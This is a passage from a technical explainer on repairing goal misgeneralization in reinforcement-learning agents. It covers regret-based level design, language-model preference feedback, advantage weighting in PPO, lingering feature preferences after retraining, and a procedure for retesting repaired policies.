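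- **No separating levels at all:** ACCEL failed when its edits could not separate the goals. When the team allowed edits that moved the cheese away from the corner, it could succeed even from a share of zero.
- **Poor estimates of the best return:** in the maze with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it relied on the highest return so far.

The last failure can happen when all three chests in a level could be opened, but no policy has opened more than one there. A policy that opens one then appears to have no regret, so the adversary discards a level it should have kept.

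*SPADE* (2026) estimates regret for language-model agents by comparing an agent's return with and without a hint. A large gap means the agent could solve the task but doesn't yet solve it without help. Hints sometimes misled the smaller models, making their estimated regret negative. The method also needs an agent that can use hints, and a maze policy trained on images can't.

Sometimes developers can't train the policy in altered levels, or have no reward available there. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to work around this with GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 recordings of a maze policy, and in 80% of queries it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the policy in mazes with the cheese moved, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of recordings, and trained a reward model on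 its preferences. Finally, they finished training the policy in the original mazes with this reward model.

The region where the cheese appeared during training came in ten sizes. For seven of them, performance improved on levels with the cheese in random places. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in the same corner. A penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has no effect if the cheese is never elsewhere during training, so even a good reward model can't replace varied levels.

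### How the advantage function affects habits

Policy confounding, in which a policy's own habits create the misleading correlation, may have a cheaper remedy. Algorithms such as PPO adjust the probability of each action the policy took according to a weight. The weight could be Q(s, a), the future reward expected after action a in state s. Most implementations instead use the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of the situation as the policy represents it. *Breaking Habits* shows that the advantage equals

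A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Φ(s) is the part of the state that the policy uses. P is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs with the same Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average Q of the other pairs in that group. More common pairs get smaller weights.

In the corridor with a key and a door, suppose the policy observes only its location. Going right at location 6 earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so Q stays at 1 and 0 throughout training. Early on, when the policy chooses the best move half the time, it has the key in 83% of its visits to location 6. The advantage of going right is then 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Once the policy chooses the best move 90% of the time, it almost always has the key there, and the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994.

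Training on Q therefore keeps reinforcing "go right at location 6", and the rare failures without the key have no effect. Training on advantages nearly stops reinforcing the habit and responds strongly to each failure. With unlimited data, the two methods would produce the same average adjustment, but they differ because training uses small batches, which may contain no failures.

*Breaking Habits* tested this in three gridworlds with ten seeds each. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the original tasks and in versions that forced them off their usual routes, while agents trained on Q did poorly in the altered versions. In the T-shaped maze with ice, the advantage-trained agents responded to the coloured signal throughout, but the Q-trained agents ignored it after the start.

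Most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard range, and this rescaling removed the benefit in the corridor. That may be why Suau and colleagues earlier found that PPO agents formed such habits. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in two of the tasks but had little effect in the T-shaped maze.

The author draws no conclusions about more complex environments. Delfosse and colleagues also normalized the advantages of their Pong agents, but skipping this step would probably not have prevented the shortcut, because the game itself makes the opponent follow the ball.

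| Repair | What it requires | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mask an object | Knowing which object misleads the policy, and inputs that separate it from the rest | Another stand-in remains, or the object is also useful |
| Vary the training levels | Knowing which correlation to break, and a correct reward in the new levels | The new levels are too rare |
| Minimise the maximum regret | A way to generate separating levels, and a good estimate of the best return | Such levels never arise, or the estimate is too low |
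| Learn from a language model's preferences | A model that can judge recorded play | The training levels never separate the goals |
| Train on advantages without normalizing them | Access to the training program | The environment creates the correlation |

### Moving to the next correlated feature

A repair removes the reason to rely on one feature, but other features may predict the reward just as well. If a driving policy can no longer see the brake light on the dashboard, it may rely on the car's speed instead. A CoinRun policy trained with the wall hidden could still run right, because the coin would still be at the end of the level.

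Another problem with retraining an existing policy is that preferences from its earlier training can persist, as Brown and Young (2026) found in mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object. Afterwards they had each agent choose between two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature.

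A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. In it, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features equally until they sum to 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red already provides half the required value, so the cross gains only 0.25. If offered a black diamond and a black cross, this agent would prefer the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only a cross.

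Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that left out the first stage. They trained each agent with a single seed and used only one kind of network.

The new levels used to repair a policy should separate the intended object from everything the policy already pursues. If the coin moves but usually remains on the path to the wall, running right will still earn reward. Comparing the repaired policy with one trained from scratch on the new levels would show whether the old preferences are limiting the repair.

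### A procedure for retesting

1. **Set some altered levels aside before the repair.** Nobody should use them for training or for choosing which version of the policy to keep. Some should break the correlation in ways that the repair did not, for example by putting the cheese below and to the right of the mouse.
2. **Repeat the original tests.** These include ordinary levels, scenes that separate the suspect from the intended object, and a harmless change of similar size. If a mask removed the suspect, moving it is no longer informative, and the intended object is the one to move.
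3. **Search for new suspects.** The repaired policy may follow different routes, so the old recordings are out of date. After screening new ones, the investigator can set one feature at a time to an unusual value, as Gajcin and Dusparic do. With N features that each take M values, there are at most N × M such changes to a scene, so it makes sense to begin with the features most closely correlated with the intended object.
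4. **Repeat the whole repair with several seeds.** In the colour-versus-shape study, a different seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. The investigator should also train unrepaired policies with the same seeds, because some of those may pass by luck.
5. **Replace the reserved levels after a failure.** Once someone has used them to improve the repair, they can no longer provide an independent test.

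The number of training seeds limits what one can conclude about the repair method. If three policies retrained with different seeds all pass, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If ten out of ten pass, the upper bound is 26%, and if 30 out of 30 pass, it is about 10%. Someone who plans to deploy only one of the policies can instead test that policy in many more scenes, since its own behaviour matters more than how often the method works.
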